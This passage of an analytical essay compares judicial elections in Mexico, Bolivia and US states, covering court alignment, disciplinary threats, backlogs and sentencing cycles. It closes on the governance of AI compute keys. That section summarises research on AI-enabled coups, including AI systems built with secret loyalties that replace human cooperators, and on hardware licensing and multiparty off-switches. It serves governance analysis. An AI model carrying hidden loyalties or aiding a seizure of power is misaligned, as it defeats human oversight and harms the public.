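Del Rosario argues that this standard cannot work against a national operation, because the effects are spread over tens of thousands of polling stations and none looks decisive on its own. The worked example supports this criticism, since a bloc of 10% of voters would add on average about 15 votes per polling station for each candidate on the list, which nobody examining one station would notice. The tribunal could instead accept strong statistical evidence and require whoever benefited to rebut it.

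The majority also had reasons for caution. A statistical match can show that many people copied a list, but not that anyone forced or paid them to, and judges who annul elections based on patterns could annul an honest one. But nobody with the power to investigate how the lists were printed and distributed had done so thoroughly before the tribunal ruled. The tribunal's judges also owed their extended terms to the amendment that created the election, which made it harder for the losers to trust them.

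### What the public and the candidates thought

Driscoll and Nelson, who had studied Bolivia's judicial elections, surveyed Mexicans with Matheus Zanetti in the weeks after the vote. They asked people to rate the election's fairness from one to five.

| Group | Unfair (1 or 2) | No or little confidence in the count |
|---|---|---|
| General public | 43.9% | 60.1% |
| Lawyers | 39.3% | 46.5% |
| Candidates | 56.3% | 66.7% |

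Only 26.5% of the public thought the election was fair, down from 31.4% in March, before the vote. About 45% of the candidates who called it unfair mentioned voting lists when explaining why, compared with about 10% of the lawyers who did.

None of these samples represents its group exactly. The public survey was online and overrepresented young and well-off people. Only 278 of 3,414 candidates replied, and 37 of those said they had won, so the results mostly reflect the views of losing candidates. The fall in the public's rating is more informative because the researchers followed the same people over time.

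Majorities of the public, lawyers and candidates supported an exam for candidates (71%, 85% and 87% respectively) and wanted polling staff to count the votes on site. The 2026 amendment includes both measures. Only 19% of the public and 16% of candidates wanted parties to endorse candidates openly. Open endorsements would at least show voters who was recommending whom, which most of the lists did not.

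### The OEA's verdict and Sheinbaum's defence

The OEA mission published its preliminary report on 6 June, five days after the vote. The mission described election day as generally calm and praised the polling staff, but said the origins of the nine justices raised reasonable doubts about the Court's independence from the executive. It advised other countries in the region not to copy Mexico's way of choosing judges.

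This was unusually blunt for election observers, who normally suggest improvements and leave the choice of system to the country. The mission argued that any such reform should be gradual and based on open debate and a thorough diagnosis of the courts' problems. It also found no guarantee that the winners had the skills their posts required.

Sheinbaum called the election a complete success and noted that about 13 million people had voted. When the OEA mission gave its advice, she replied that observers had no role in judging how Mexico selects its judges. Her reply has some diplomatic merit, although Mexico had welcomed the mission, and the mission had explained its reasoning at length.

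Critics usually give the turnout argument too little credit. Thirteen million voters are a broader source of authority than the one president and 128 senators who chose the Supreme Court under the old system. But the argument holds only if those voters made the choice. The executive's committee had already selected the candidates who won the six open seats, and as many as a quarter of voters may have copied all nine names from a list whose authors remain unknown.

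## Mexico's elected judges in office since September 2025

The winners took office on 1 September 2025. In one sense the Supreme Court was aligned with the government from that day, because presidents from Morena had nominated or appointed all nine justices. It is harder to establish whether the justices also rule as the government wants, because the most useful figures are scarce and the new Disciplinary Tribunal may be influencing judges in ways that leave no record.

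### The justices' ties to the government

Before the new Court began work, the magazine Americas Quarterly described the three justices who kept their seats, Lenia Batres, Yasmín Esquivel and Loretta Ortiz, as pro-Morena. Batres's brother Martí replaced Claudia Sheinbaum as mayor of Mexico City and later took a senior post in the federal government. The husbands of Esquivel and Ortiz were close to López Obrador as government contractors or political advisers. A relative's career is weak evidence of how a judge will rule, but all three justices had also consistently voted to expand the armed forces' role in civilian affairs.

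Among the six newcomers, María Estela Ríos had been López Obrador's legal counsel, according to Cuarto Poder's *Rinde Hugo Aguilar primer informe de actividades en SCJN*. She and the three continuing justices make four, enough to save any challenged law, because striking one down takes six of the nine votes. The government can therefore protect its laws without a loyal majority on the Court.

### What the available counts measure

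The consultancy Integralia counted 196 matters that the federal government brought to the Court in its first 11 months (López Landó, 2026, *Corte con ministros electos resuelve 505 casos menos*). The justices struck down the rules the government challenged in 53 of them and upheld the rules in full or in part in 11. The government won 53 of these 64 decisions, or 83%. The other 132 matters may be pending or have ended without a ruling on the merits.

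An 83% success rate is weak evidence of capture. A government that goes to court is normally challenging someone else's rules, such as a state's, and its lawyers can choose the cases they expect to win. The previous Court may have ruled for the government just as often. The count also leaves out the more important cases, in which others challenge the federal government's own laws and decrees.

Figures for those cases are hard to find, as are counts of how often the nine justices split and comparisons with the old Court. One reason is that the Court stopped publishing its statistics while it rebuilt the system that produces them. Its president, Hugo Aguilar, defended this in a speech on 7 September 2026, saying that staff used to enter the data by hand and that the old Court never knew exactly how many cases it had (Aguilar Ortiz, 2026, *Palabras del ministro Hugo Aguilar Ortiz*). That may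 well be true, but suspending publication made the new Court's first year harder to check.

Aguilar also said that the justices debate intensely and write separate opinions, always in public session. If so, researchers could build the missing count from the sessions. They would need to record who sued in every challenge to a federal law under both Courts, and compare how often the laws survived and by how many votes.

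Even that count would have a large gap, because nobody has been able to challenge a constitutional amendment in court since October 2024. The governing coalition can put its most disputed measures in the constitution, where the justices can't review them. The Court then has fewer chances to show whether it would block the government on something important.

### The cases the government has stopped losing

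A year after the judicial election, specialists concluded that the government no longer loses high-profile cases at the Supreme Court, according to Vanguardia's *Sale 4T ‘ganona’ con sus jueces* (2026). The cases involved tax debts worth billions of pesos, some owed by business owners who criticise the government, as well as frozen bank accounts and reforms promoted by the ruling party. This is an expert judgement rather than a count of rulings, but it covers cases in which the government has a lot to lose.

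The most troubling of these rulings allows the Financial Intelligence Unit, an arm of the finance ministry, to freeze the bank accounts of people and companies without a court order if it suspects money laundering. Valdés and González (2026) point out in *A preliminary assessment of the new Mexican Supreme Court’s performance so far* that this reversed the Court's 2018 precedent. They think it weakens due process and the presumption of innocence.

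The unit can reasonably freeze an account before going to court in an emergency, if the freeze is short and a judge reviews it soon afterwards. Money can leave an account in seconds, and a launderer who hears about a court application will move it. That risk does not justify letting an arm of the government freeze accounts on suspicion alone, because it could use the same power against an opposition politician or a newspaper.

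Reversals were strong evidence of capture in Bolivia, but this one is weaker evidence. None of the nine justices sat on the Mexican Court in 2018, so none of them reversed their own position. Any country that replaces most of its highest court at once should expect the new judges to overturn some precedents, even if they are independent. The direction of the change still matters, and this one gave the executive more power over private citizens.

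The tax rulings are harder to interpret, because a rich critic of the government can also owe a lot of tax. Aguilar said that the old Court used to admit cases and leave them undecided, and that some people had used the Court to delay matters for private gain. If he is right, some of the government's victories were overdue. Distinguishing fair collection from political punishment would require checking whether the Court is equally strict with companies that support the government. Samsung's pending dispute with the tax authority over 6,714 million pesos may help a little, because Samsung is not a domestic political opponent. If Samsung loses too, the Court may favour the tax authority in general.

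Two other outcomes suited the government but are weaker evidence. Norte Digital, which published López Landó's article, also reported that the Court upheld the state's exclusive right to exploit lithium, over the opposition's objections. A court could rule that way for ordinary legal reasons, and the ruling does not help the governing party stay in power. In the other case, judges had asked the Court to review the pay cut promoted by López Obrador. According to the newspaper El Cronista, the justices declared the request moot 14 months after the judges filed it. The cut stayed in place, but the Court did not rule that it was lawful.

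The best evidence of the Court's independence would be an important case that the federal government lost. In a speech defending that independence, Aguilar said the justices had struck down some laws and upheld others, but he did not name such a case, even though the speech was an obvious place to mention one.

On this evidence, the Court behaves as an aligned bench. The case for capture is weaker than in Bolivia, where the Constitutional Tribunal overrode a plain constitutional term limit to keep one president in office. Mexico's justices have not yet faced a comparable test. They may face one soon, because the Court has yet to settle whether mandatory pre-trial detention is constitutional and how it can be used. Under this policy, people accused of certain crimes are automatically jailed while they await trial.

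### The Disciplinary Tribunal at work

For judges below the Supreme Court, the Disciplinary Tribunal may matter more than the elections because it can dismiss them. Michael Nelson makes this point in a discussion in *Mexico's Judicial Elections* (Driscoll, Nelson and Ríos-Figueroa, 2026), arguing that the tribunal gives the government control over judges after their election. He also says that it can reverse their decisions. That seems to go too far, since the sanctions in the 2024 amendment apply to judges and not to their rulings, but the threat of dismissal may still deter judges from making some rulings.

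Two of the tribunal's five members, its president Celia Maya and Eva Verónica de Gyvés, have eight-year terms, and the other three have five-year terms. The executive nominated three of the five members. That makes it hard to accept the claim in the Tribunal de Disciplina Judicial's *Primer informe* (2026) that the popular vote gave the institution genuine independence because its members do not owe their posts to a party. Julio Ríos-Figueroa describes the members as having close ties to the government.

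The first report also criticises the old Federal Judicial Council because its president imposed decisions on the other members. This is a fair complaint, but the new tribunal has its own bodies for investigating and evaluating judges, and it can also decide their punishment.

Bernardo Bátiz, a member of the tribunal, said at the opening ceremony that it was not meant to persecute anybody. He thinks discipline is compatible with independence if the procedures are clear and the tribunal gives proper reasons. Those are good standards, though an outside court would be better placed to enforce them.

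The tribunal inherited 620 case files. It then received 2,168 complaints between September and December 2025, according to the news outlet Vocero. That is more than one for each of Mexico's roughly 1,800 federal judges, although some complaints probably concerned court staff, whom the tribunal also disciplines. Over about the same period, its five members held 21 sessions and resolved 195 matters.

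People who lose in court often complain about the judge, so many of these complaints are probably baseless. The totals do not show how many judges the tribunal punished or for what. It is unclear whether the tribunal has punished anyone for the content of a ruling. Its members have publicly promised to act against corruption, unjustified delay and serious neglect of duty, all proper reasons to discipline a judge.

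The states have their own disciplinary tribunals, with similar problems. In a chapter of Campos and Ramírez Reynoso's collection, Susana Camacho of the think tank México Evalúa and Ina Zoon of CICA examined the members elected in 2025 and found, to varying degrees, people with potential conflicts of interest linked to state governments. A state judge who rules against a governor may later have to answer to a former colleague of that governor.

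### How a threat works when nobody uses it

A tribunal can influence judges without punishing any of them. Suppose a district judge with eight years left in office believes that ruling against the government raises the chance of dismissal by 2 percentage points. The expected loss is 2% of the remaining 96 months' pay, or about two months' pay. Many judges would accept that loss to decide an important case correctly.

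But the risk accumulates over repeated rulings. If the risks are independent, a judge who makes *n* such rulings keeps the post with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

| Rulings against the government | Chance of dismissal if each adds 2% | Chance of dismissal if each adds 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 5% |
| 5 | 10% | 23% |
| 20 | 33% | 64% |

These probabilities are invented, but they illustrate why the threat may do more harm in ordinary cases than in famous ones. A judge might risk ruling against the government once, over a matter of conscience, but avoid doing so in the permit and detention cases that come up every month, and the public would remember the brave ruling without hearing about the routine ones.

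A record with no political sanctions could mean either that the tribunal is harmless or that judges fear it enough to avoid rulings it might punish. The broad grounds for discipline, such as a lack of "excellence", add to this caution because judges cannot be sure which rulings are safe.

Researchers could study the roughly half of circuit magistrates and district judges who have not yet faced voters but have been answerable to the new tribunal since September 2025. If these judges began ruling for the government more often after that date, their own election could not be the cause. They might fear discipline, or they might want the government's support in 2028, so researchers would have to look separately at judges who plan to retire.

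In its first-year evaluation, the tribunal examined 851 elected judges and found the work of 762 satisfactory and 89 unsatisfactory, according to Aguilar Ortiz. Under the 2024 amendment, a judge who fails gets training first. A judge who still does not improve can be suspended for up to a year and then dismissed.

A failure rate of about 10% suggests that the evaluation was more than a formality, which is good for people who appear before weak judges. But it also means that 89 judges need the tribunal's approval to keep their jobs. Publishing the criteria and the reasons for each result would make it much harder to use the evaluations to punish judges for their rulings.

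### Less experience and wider access

Ríos-Figueroa and colleagues found that the elected federal judges had on average 15 fewer years of experience than career judges, and that 48% of the elected judges had never worked in the federal judiciary. Among the elected judges, 48% had a master's degree and 9% a doctorate, compared with 60% and 16% of career judges.

The study measured experience as the years between a person's law degree and 2025. This measure favors outsiders because it counts every year since graduation, even for a lawyer who has never argued a case. Some of the elected judges were sitting judges who had kept their posts, and they probably raised the group's average. The gap between career judges and newcomers is therefore probably wider than 15 years.

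The same figures are evidence that the reformers kept their promise to open the courts. Under the old system, rising from the lower ranks to an appeals court took an average of 19 years and required merit exams. Almost half of the elected judges did not come up through those ranks at all. Some of them may be able lawyers whom the old system would have kept out, and outsiders can notice bad habits that insiders take for granted.

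Still, Mexico could have let outsiders become judges without giving up on competence, by having them sit the same anonymous exams as court employees and counting work as a defence lawyer or professor towards the requirements. Instead, the entry rules for the 2025 election required little more than good grades and five letters of recommendation. Ríos-Figueroa considers the loss of professionalism perhaps the worst consequence of the reform.

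Inexperience can also make a judge less independent. A judge who does not know the law well will find it harder to explain why a government lawyer is wrong, and may worry more about being evaluated. Career judges, however, had reason to please superiors who could help them get promoted.

Early reports on the new judges' work are unfavorable. Bloomberg found courts struggling with resignations and backlogs, and legal experts described some rulings as deeply flawed, according to Mexico News Daily's *In Bloomberg report, business sector bashes Mexico’s new judiciary*. At least nine newly elected judges had resigned, but that is only about 1% of those elected and does not show that the system is collapsing. Business sources have their own interests, especially when courts are ordering companies to pay more tax. But businesses with a lot at stake can afford good lawyers, who would notice serious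 legal errors.

Ángel María Salvador Ferrer and Juan Morey of Documenta, a civil-society group, write in Campos and Ramírez Reynoso that the new entry requirements for judges do not address the existing problems in the supervision of prison sentences. They also think the judges who do this work could be especially vulnerable because it is so closely tied to the executive. Prisoners have little money or public sympathy, and few people would notice if a judge stopped ruling against the prison authorities.

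### The backlog

The elected justices resolved fewer cases than their predecessors. López Landó gives the totals for both Courts, taken from a review by the magazine Expansión Política that used the Court's own figures.

| | Old Court, September 2024 to July 2025 | New Court, September 2025 to July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cases resolved | 2,860 | 2,355 |
| Justices | 11 | 9 |
| Cases per justice | 260 | 262 |

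The total fell by 18%, but the number of cases per justice barely changed. Most of the fall therefore seems to be due to the new Court's design, which has fewer justices and no chambers. Integralia also attributes part of the drop to the loss of the chambers. The 2026 amendment partly reverses that loss.

Aguilar gave a much more favorable account, telling the audience that the Court had no backlog. He said it had 15,051 cases in its first year, including those it inherited, and resolved 13,231, or 88%. Of the 1,479 cases left by the old Court, some dating from 2014, only 44 remained.

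His own figures do not quite support this. The full Court decided only 2,640 of the 13,231 cases, and the other 10,591 ended by order (*acuerdo*). Orders are a legitimate way to clear cases the Court should not hear, and Aguilar noted that it rejects more than 90% of one common type of appeal. But an order takes far less work than a judgment. Without the cases that ended by order, 4,460 remain, and the Court resolved 59% of them.

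The number of pending cases also seems to have risen. Subtracting the cases resolved from the total leaves 1,820, which is 23% more than the 1,479 the new justices inherited. They cleared almost all of the old cases while newer ones accumulated. Aguilar said that since late July the Court had been resolving more cases than it received, so the backlog may already be shrinking. He also said that the old Court had left unregistered files, which would make the true starting figure higher.

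José Ramón Cossío, a retired justice who opposes the reform, put the backlog at about 60% in an interview for *A un año de elección judicial* (Rodríguez 2026). Aguilar's figures for the Supreme Court imply 12% if orders count and 41% if they do not. Cossío's figure therefore looks too high for the Supreme Court, though he was also talking about the other elected judges and may have had the lower courts in mind.

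A backlog also gives some power to whoever controls the calendar. Integralia's *Decimoprimer Reporte Judicial* (2025) described how the new Court ranked its cases by urgency, starting with those related to presidential emergency decrees. Hearing urgent cases first is reasonable, but the government has an advantage if its own priorities move to the front while challenges to its decisions wait for years.

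### What the Court says it has improved

Aguilar announced that the Court will begin assigning cases to justices at random, which could make it more independent. Until then, staff had assigned cases by hand, with what Aguilar called a high degree of subjectivity. The justice who gets a case drafts the ruling, so whoever assigns it can influence the result without giving orders. Aguilar presented manual assignment as a fault of the old system, but the elected Court had also used it throughout its first year.

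The Court's most substantial achievement may be improving Indigenous people's access to justice. Aguilar opened his speech in Mixtec. The justices held a session in Tenejapa, Chiapas, and met 965 authorities from 664 communities. They also ruled that Indigenous communities may take part as interested parties in constitutional disputes that affect their rights. The federal public defenders, who now belong to the judiciary's new administrative body, opened 12 offices for intercultural legal advice and handled 57,659 requests, about 27% more than in the previous period.

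These changes help people whom Mexican courts had long ignored, and an independent court could have made all of them. But they are not evidence of independence, because a court aligned with the president could make most of them without ruling against the federal government.

Aguilar said that the Court talks with the other branches but decides with complete freedom. Sheinbaum sat in the front row, with the justices behind her, and the heads of both chambers of Congress, the attorney general and the military chiefs were also there. Politicians attend judicial ceremonies in many countries, so the guest list means little by itself, but the setting was awkward for a speech on independence. Cuarto Poder reported that justices embraced and kissed the president afterwards.

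### Public trust and the ruling in Jalisco

Supporters had expected the vote itself to give the judges authority. Cossío thinks it failed to, and that the judges can now earn legitimacy only through their rulings. He blames the voting lists and the turnout, which he put at about 10% (the official figure was 13%).

Some of the distrust predates the judges' first rulings. Among people who told Driscoll and colleagues they had not voted, about 45% said they doubted the process could be trusted, and another 30% said they lacked the information to take part. Given the opposition's boycott, some of those doubts probably followed party lines. Good rulings might persuade people who were simply confused, but those who think the government chose the winners will be much harder to persuade.

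The justices drew public criticism for buying nine armoured vehicles at more than a million pesos each, and then said that judges facing threats would use them. Former judges at the event where Cossío spoke complained that many courts lack computers and photocopiers. When a reporter asked Sheinbaum whether the Supreme Court was biased towards Morena, she said the Court would have to answer that itself and pointed to the openness of its decision-making.

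In August 2026 a federal judge in Jalisco declared the reform unconstitutional, finding that Congress had broken the rules for passing it, exceeded its powers and violated judicial independence, according to El Imparcial's *A casi un año de su entrada en vigor* (2026). The threat of discipline has evidently not silenced every judge. But about half of the federal judges of this rank have yet to face an election, and any of them would have a personal interest in ending the system. The ruling therefore does not show that elected judges are willing to defy the government.

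The ruling is likely to have little practical effect, given the 2024 limits on amparo and on challenges to constitutional amendments. Its current status is unclear. If an appeal reaches the Supreme Court, nine justices who won their seats under the reform will have to decide whether the reform was valid.

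## Elected judges in US states: a comparison

Bolivia and Mexico had popular voting and party control of the candidate list introduced together, so it is hard to tell which led to judges aligned with the ruling party. US states help separate the two effects because many have elected judges since the nineteenth century, and in their contested races no ruling party can decide alone who appears on the ballot.

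### Three kinds of election

Thirty-eight states hold some kind of election for their top court, according to Ballotpedia's *State supreme court elections, 2028*. In the other 12, governors or legislators appoint the justices. The counts in the table come from Wisconsin Watch (2025).

| Form | What the voter decides | States using it for their top court |
|---|---|---|
| Partisan | Which candidate to choose, with party labels | 8 |
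| Nonpartisan | Which candidate to choose, without labels | 13 |
| Retention | Whether a sitting justice should stay, yes or no | 20 |

Some states use two forms. Pennsylvania, for example, elects new judges in partisan races and later holds retention votes on them.

Retention votes usually follow appointment, under a system that Missouri introduced in 1940. A commission shortlists applicants, the governor picks one, and voters later decide whether to keep that person. Since 1990 justices have won 98% of these votes, according to Ballotpedia's *State supreme court retention election results, 1990-present*. Bob Lewis, a Republican legislator in Kansas, called the retention vote "a rubber stamp" because voters can only accept or reject the official choice. The criticism is fair, but a majority of "no" votes does remove the judge, whereas in Bolivia's 2017 judicial election every winner took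 office even though most voters spoiled their ballots.

Republicans in Kansas had supermajorities in both chambers and disliked their top court's rulings on abortion and school funding. They proposed switching to elected justices, but the change needed voters' approval. Kansans rejected it on 4 August 2026, with about 62% against in that night's count (Smith, Hall and Carpenter, 2026, *Kansas voters reject constitutional amendment on judicial selection by wide margin*). In Mexico, Morena's supermajority needed approval only from state legislatures, not voters, and got it within a day.

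### Why states began electing judges

In 1832, Mississippi became the first state to elect its top court, with the aim of weakening it. Most states that followed wanted stronger courts. *Economic Crisis and the Rise of Judicial Elections and Judicial Review* (Shugerman 2010) traces the change to the financial panics of 1837 and 1839. Legislatures had spent recklessly on public works such as canals, and eight states defaulted on their loans in the depression that followed. Judicial appointments had meanwhile become a form of party patronage, so the courts were a poor check on the politicians whom the public blamed. Between 1846 and 1853, twenty states adopted judicial elections.

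Opponents of judicial elections mocked the idea that "the same people who appoint very bad representatives would appoint very good judges". The reformers replied that legislators had stopped serving the people who elected them. They argued that judges with their own mandate from voters would owe nothing to the legislature and would be more willing to strike down its laws.

In the 24 states that Shugerman counted, elected courts annulled state laws in 119 cases in the 1850s and appointed courts in 30. In the 1840s the total for both was 58. But New York and Indiana account for half of the 119, and Maryland's appointed judges annulled more laws in the 1840s than its elected judges did in the 1850s. Shugerman concludes that elections were "neither a necessary nor a sufficient cause" of the increase. Anger at legislatures probably encouraged both elected and appointed judges to annul laws.

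In the discussion by Driscoll and colleagues, Michael Nelson compares the Jacksonian Democrats, the populists who introduced judicial elections in the United States, with the governments of López Obrador and Sheinbaum. Both promised to take power from a corrupt establishment. The comparison fits Mississippi better than the later wave of states, where moderates and some conservatives also supported the change. The American constitutional conventions of the 1840s and 1850s tried to restrain legislatures, and wrote debt limits into the same constitutions. In Mexico, by contrast, the party that controlled the legislature designed the elections after the Supreme Court had blocked its laws.

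### Wisconsin in 2025

Nelson advises countries that want to elect judges to copy the American rules, with broad access to the ballot, real campaigns and simple ballots. Wisconsin's Supreme Court election of April 2025 shows how much those rules can differ from Mexico's and Bolivia's. The Bolivian column describes the Constitutional Tribunal.

| | Bolivia, 2017 | Mexico, 2025 | Wisconsin, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
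| Who drew up the list | Legislators, with MAS holding two-thirds | Three committees, two of them controlled by the governing coalition | No official shortlist |
| Campaigning | Banned | Allowed, without donations or paid advertising | Allowed, with very heavy spending |
| Seats filled | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 | 1 of 7 |
| Candidates for the court on each ballot | 4 | 64 | 2 |

With only two candidates, voters had little need for the cues that mattered elsewhere, such as ballot position in Bolivia or voting lists in Mexico. Filling one seat at a time also slows any takeover. A party with no seats on Wisconsin's court would have to win four elections to get a majority, and its opponents could campaign against it each time.

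The race was officially nonpartisan, but the parties were openly involved. Democrats backed Susan Crawford, while President Trump and the billionaire Elon Musk endorsed Brad Schimel. Both candidates were county judges. Crawford won by ten points, according to WisPolitics, and kept the court's 4-3 liberal majority. Nearly 2.4 million people voted, a record for the court (Pirlot 2026, *Voter turnout in Wisconsin Supreme Court elections in the past decade*). Turnout fell to about 1.5 million in the next contest, in April 2026.

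The campaign cost $144.5 million, or about $60 per ballot. That was more than candidates and their supporters spent on all 68 state supreme court contests in 2021 and 2022. Musk spent $55.9 million to support Schimel while his company Tesla was suing to overturn a Wisconsin law that stops carmakers from owning dealerships. FOX6's *Wisconsin Supreme Court race spending tops $100M* (2025) cited an early count in which Schimel's side had outspent Crawford's by almost $8 million.

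In Wisconsin, the candidate whom the US president endorsed lost to Crawford despite having more financial support. In Mexico, by contrast, people nominated by the president's committee won all six open seats on the Supreme Court. Crawford received $11.8 million from state, local and national Democratic parties, however, so her victory does not show that Wisconsin's court is free of party influence.

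A 2020 ruling is better evidence of independence. Trump sued to throw out more than 220,000 absentee ballots from two Democratic-leaning counties, and the court, which had a conservative majority, rejected the suit 4-3. At least one conservative justice must have voted against a president from their own side when the presidency was at stake, though one switched vote would have reversed the result.

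### Longer sentences before elections

Competition also has drawbacks, and the best evidence of them comes from criminal sentencing. Huber and Gordon (2004), in *Accountability and Coercion*, examined 22,095 sentences for aggravated assault, rape and robbery in Pennsylvania in the 1990s. Judges there face a retention vote every ten years. Their sentences were about three months longer when a vote was imminent than when they had just won one, a large effect given a median sentence of about 12 months. Across the sample, this added an estimated 1,818 to 2,705 years of prison time.

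Pennsylvania's judges worried about voters even though they had no challengers and rarely lost. Huber and Gordon argue that one publicised case can turn a poorly informed electorate against a judge. Voters hear about lenient sentences when someone reoffends but seldom hear about harsh ones, so even a moderate judge in a moderate county is safer being severe. High retention rates could therefore mean that judges are obeying public opinion rather than ignoring it.

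*Crime, punishment, and politics* (Berdejó and Yuchtman, 2013) found that judges in Washington state gave sentences about 10% longer for serious crimes at the end of their electoral cycle than at the beginning. They also exceeded the sentencing guidelines 50% more often.

North Carolina is a useful test of whether elections affect sentencing, because its judges move to a different district every six months. *Electoral Sentencing Cycles* (2023) reports that sentences rose as elections approached only when judges had an opponent and were sitting in the district that elected them. If judges were becoming stricter with experience, sentences would have risen in every district.

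Dippel and Poyker (2021), in *Rules Versus Norms*, checked whether the pattern holds more widely, using data on violent crimes from ten states. In simplified form, they estimated:

sentence = β × proximity + details of the case + judge + time and place

Proximity runs from 0 just after an election to 1 on the day of the next, so β is the number of months that an approaching election adds. The equation includes the judge, so it compares each judge with the same judge at other times. Dippel and Poyker found increases of 4.3 months in Washington, 3 in North Carolina and 15.2 in Pennsylvania. They found no statistically significant effect in the other seven states, including Virginia, where legislators appoint the judges.

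The finding is a reason not to generalise from a few states, but it does not show that the effect is absent in the others. Alabama's estimate was 4.4 months, about the same as Washington's, but its margin of error was roughly 26 months either way. Of the three positive results, only North Carolina's was significant under both main methods for measuring uncertainty.

The best predictor of these cycles was whether sitting judges tended to face challengers. This fits North Carolina well but Pennsylvania badly. Kansas uses partisan elections in some districts and retention votes in others, and earlier research cited by Dippel and Poyker found cycles only in the partisan districts. Retention votes may reduce the pressure on judges in some places but not remove it in others.

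Judicial elections may also burden defendants of some races more than others. *Racial Bias in Criminal Appeals* (Harvey and Yntiso, 2021) cites a 2017 study by Park, which found that judges facing partisan elections became harsher towards Black defendants but not towards others. In North Carolina, however, researchers found a stronger electoral cycle for white defendants.

These studies all concern judges who want another term. In Mexico, those judges are the circuit magistrates and district judges, who make up most of the elected federal bench.

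### Campaign money and rulings

In West Virginia, the head of a coal company that was appealing a $50 million verdict spent $3 million to help Brent Benjamin win a seat on the state's top court. Benjamin then cast the deciding vote to overturn the verdict. In 2009 the US Supreme Court ruled 5-4 that Benjamin should have stepped aside. The spending would have paid for itself on average if it raised the company's chance of winning the appeal by more than six percentage points.

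Shugerman cites studies in which elected judges ruled disproportionately for their campaign contributors. But donors also give to judges who already agree with them, which would produce the same pattern even if donations didn't influence rulings. A better test would compare how the same judges rule before and after they can no longer run again, because at that point they stop needing donations.

In 2005 Justice Louis Butler of the Wisconsin Supreme Court wrote a ruling that let a victim of lead-paint poisoning sue manufacturers without proving which of them was responsible. The state's main business lobby, Wisconsin Manufacturers and Commerce, spent an estimated $1.8 million to help defeat him in 2008. Two years later the court voted 4-3 to adopt, word for word, the lobby's preferred rules on when judges must step aside. Under those rules, campaign spending alone did not require a judge to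 step aside. The donors may have influenced the vote, but the rules also suited the justices, who could keep hearing their supporters' cases.

Open elections can therefore expose judges to private interests even when they keep the government from choosing the candidates. Donors on opposite sides partly check each other, as they did in 2025, but only in races that both sides think are worth the money. Elections do not have to be expensive, however. Minnesota's elections are also nonpartisan, and filling ten seats between 2013 and 2022 cost a total of $637,011, according to Wisconsin Watch. Candidates and their allies in Wisconsin spent almost $33 million over the same period.

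### Bonneau and Hall's defence

*In Defense of Judicial Elections* (2009), by the political scientists Chris Bonneau and Melinda Gann Hall, argues that expensive, contested campaigns get more people to vote in judicial races, and that voters can tell experienced challengers from weak ones. Bonneau and Hall prefer party labels because they give voters useful information and the races are still political without them.

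More recent evidence supports them on party labels. Kritzer found that partisanship increased in state supreme court elections between 1981 and 2020, most strikingly in the officially nonpartisan ones. In an October 2025 poll, 56% of Wisconsin voters wanted state supreme court candidates to run with party labels. In an earlier poll that year, 90% wanted to keep electing justices.

The main reply is that competition also changes how judges decide cases, because a challenger who gives voters a real choice also gives the judge a reason to be harsher just before an election. *The Irony of Judicial Elections* (Pozen 2008) describes an earlier era in which campaigns were quiet, sitting judges almost always won and few people voted. Judges then had less to fear from the public, but only because voters had little say over them.

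A second reply is that voters often learn little from this spending, because big donors often pay for lurid advertisements about how candidates handled criminal cases, which have little to do with a supreme court's work. Bonneau and Hall are right that voters respond to campaigns, but high turnout is weak evidence that they chose good judges. Their argument is strongest as a criticism of nonpartisan elections, where voters have to choose between parties without seeing the labels.

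### Where one party always wins

Open nominations do not guarantee a balanced court. Dippel and Poyker note that in states with partisan elections, a competitive primary within one party is often followed by an uncontested general election. The Brennan Center's *2020 State Supreme Court Elections* (2020) lists an Alabama primary in which a sitting Republican justice faced another Republican.

If the same party also holds the governorship and the legislature, voters can elect judges aligned with the other two branches even without a screening committee. A primary still gives judges who defy the party's leaders a way onto the ballot, which Bolivia's and Mexico's systems largely lack. But those judges have to win over the party's voters, who may admire the leaders the judges defied.

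The American record shows that electing judges need not give the government control of the courts, but not that open nominations would have kept Bolivia's or Mexico's courts independent. MAS and Morena were both popular, so their preferred candidates might have won anyway. US states also differ from both countries in having two established parties with wealthy supporters, and federal courts above their own, which overruled West Virginia's.

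Comparing Bolivia's 2024 judicial election with its earlier ones gives a closer comparison, because the voting rules were much the same but MAS could no longer draw up the candidate list alone. The comparison is still imperfect, since MAS had split and some contests were cancelled.

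## Electing the people who hold keys to AI compute

Judicial elections depended heavily on who wrote the list of candidates. Somebody would also have to choose the people who hold keys to AI compute, but researchers have worked out how the keys would function in far more detail than how to choose the keyholders.

### What researchers have proposed

The main reason to have compute keyholders is to stop a few people from using powerful AI against everyone else. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar warn that a very small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize power in an established democracy. A coup normally needs the cooperation of soldiers and officials, but leaders could replace those people with AI systems loyal only to the leaders. Someone inside an AI project could also build secret loyalties into its systems, or keep the strongest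 ones for their own use. The proposed remedies include audits, rules against misuse, and sharing access among several stakeholders.

Cryptographic keys are one way to enforce shared control of AI compute. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes AI chips that would start a job only after every party had cryptographically signed it, much as some nuclear weapons need more than one authorised person to unlock them. The paper presents the idea as speculative, and it may be justified only in extreme scenarios.

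*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) explains how a chip could enforce this kind of permission. The chip would contain thousands of small security circuits, and each would let essential parts of the chip work only if it had recently received a licence.

1. The circuit generates a random number that it will use only once, and sends it out, probably through the chip's owner.
2. An authoriser uses a secret key to produce a licence that is valid only for that number.
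3. The licence goes back to the circuit, which checks it and keeps its part of the chip running.

Without new licences, the chip eventually stops working. To add keyholders, the designers could make each circuit check for several signatures instead of one.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives multiparty control of training runs the lowest of four feasibility grades because nobody has built a prototype. It lists how to choose the signatories as an open question. Proposals that name keyholders usually name governments. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), the approvers would be major states, and all of them would have to sign any change to the rules their chips enforce.

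Other writers want broader oversight of AI. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) calls for several partly independent centres of control, including AI laboratories and large investors. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) proposes independent oversight bodies with the power to issue subpoenas. None of these works proposes that the public elect compute keyholders, so election is better treated as a design option than a worked-out plan.

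### The case for a public vote

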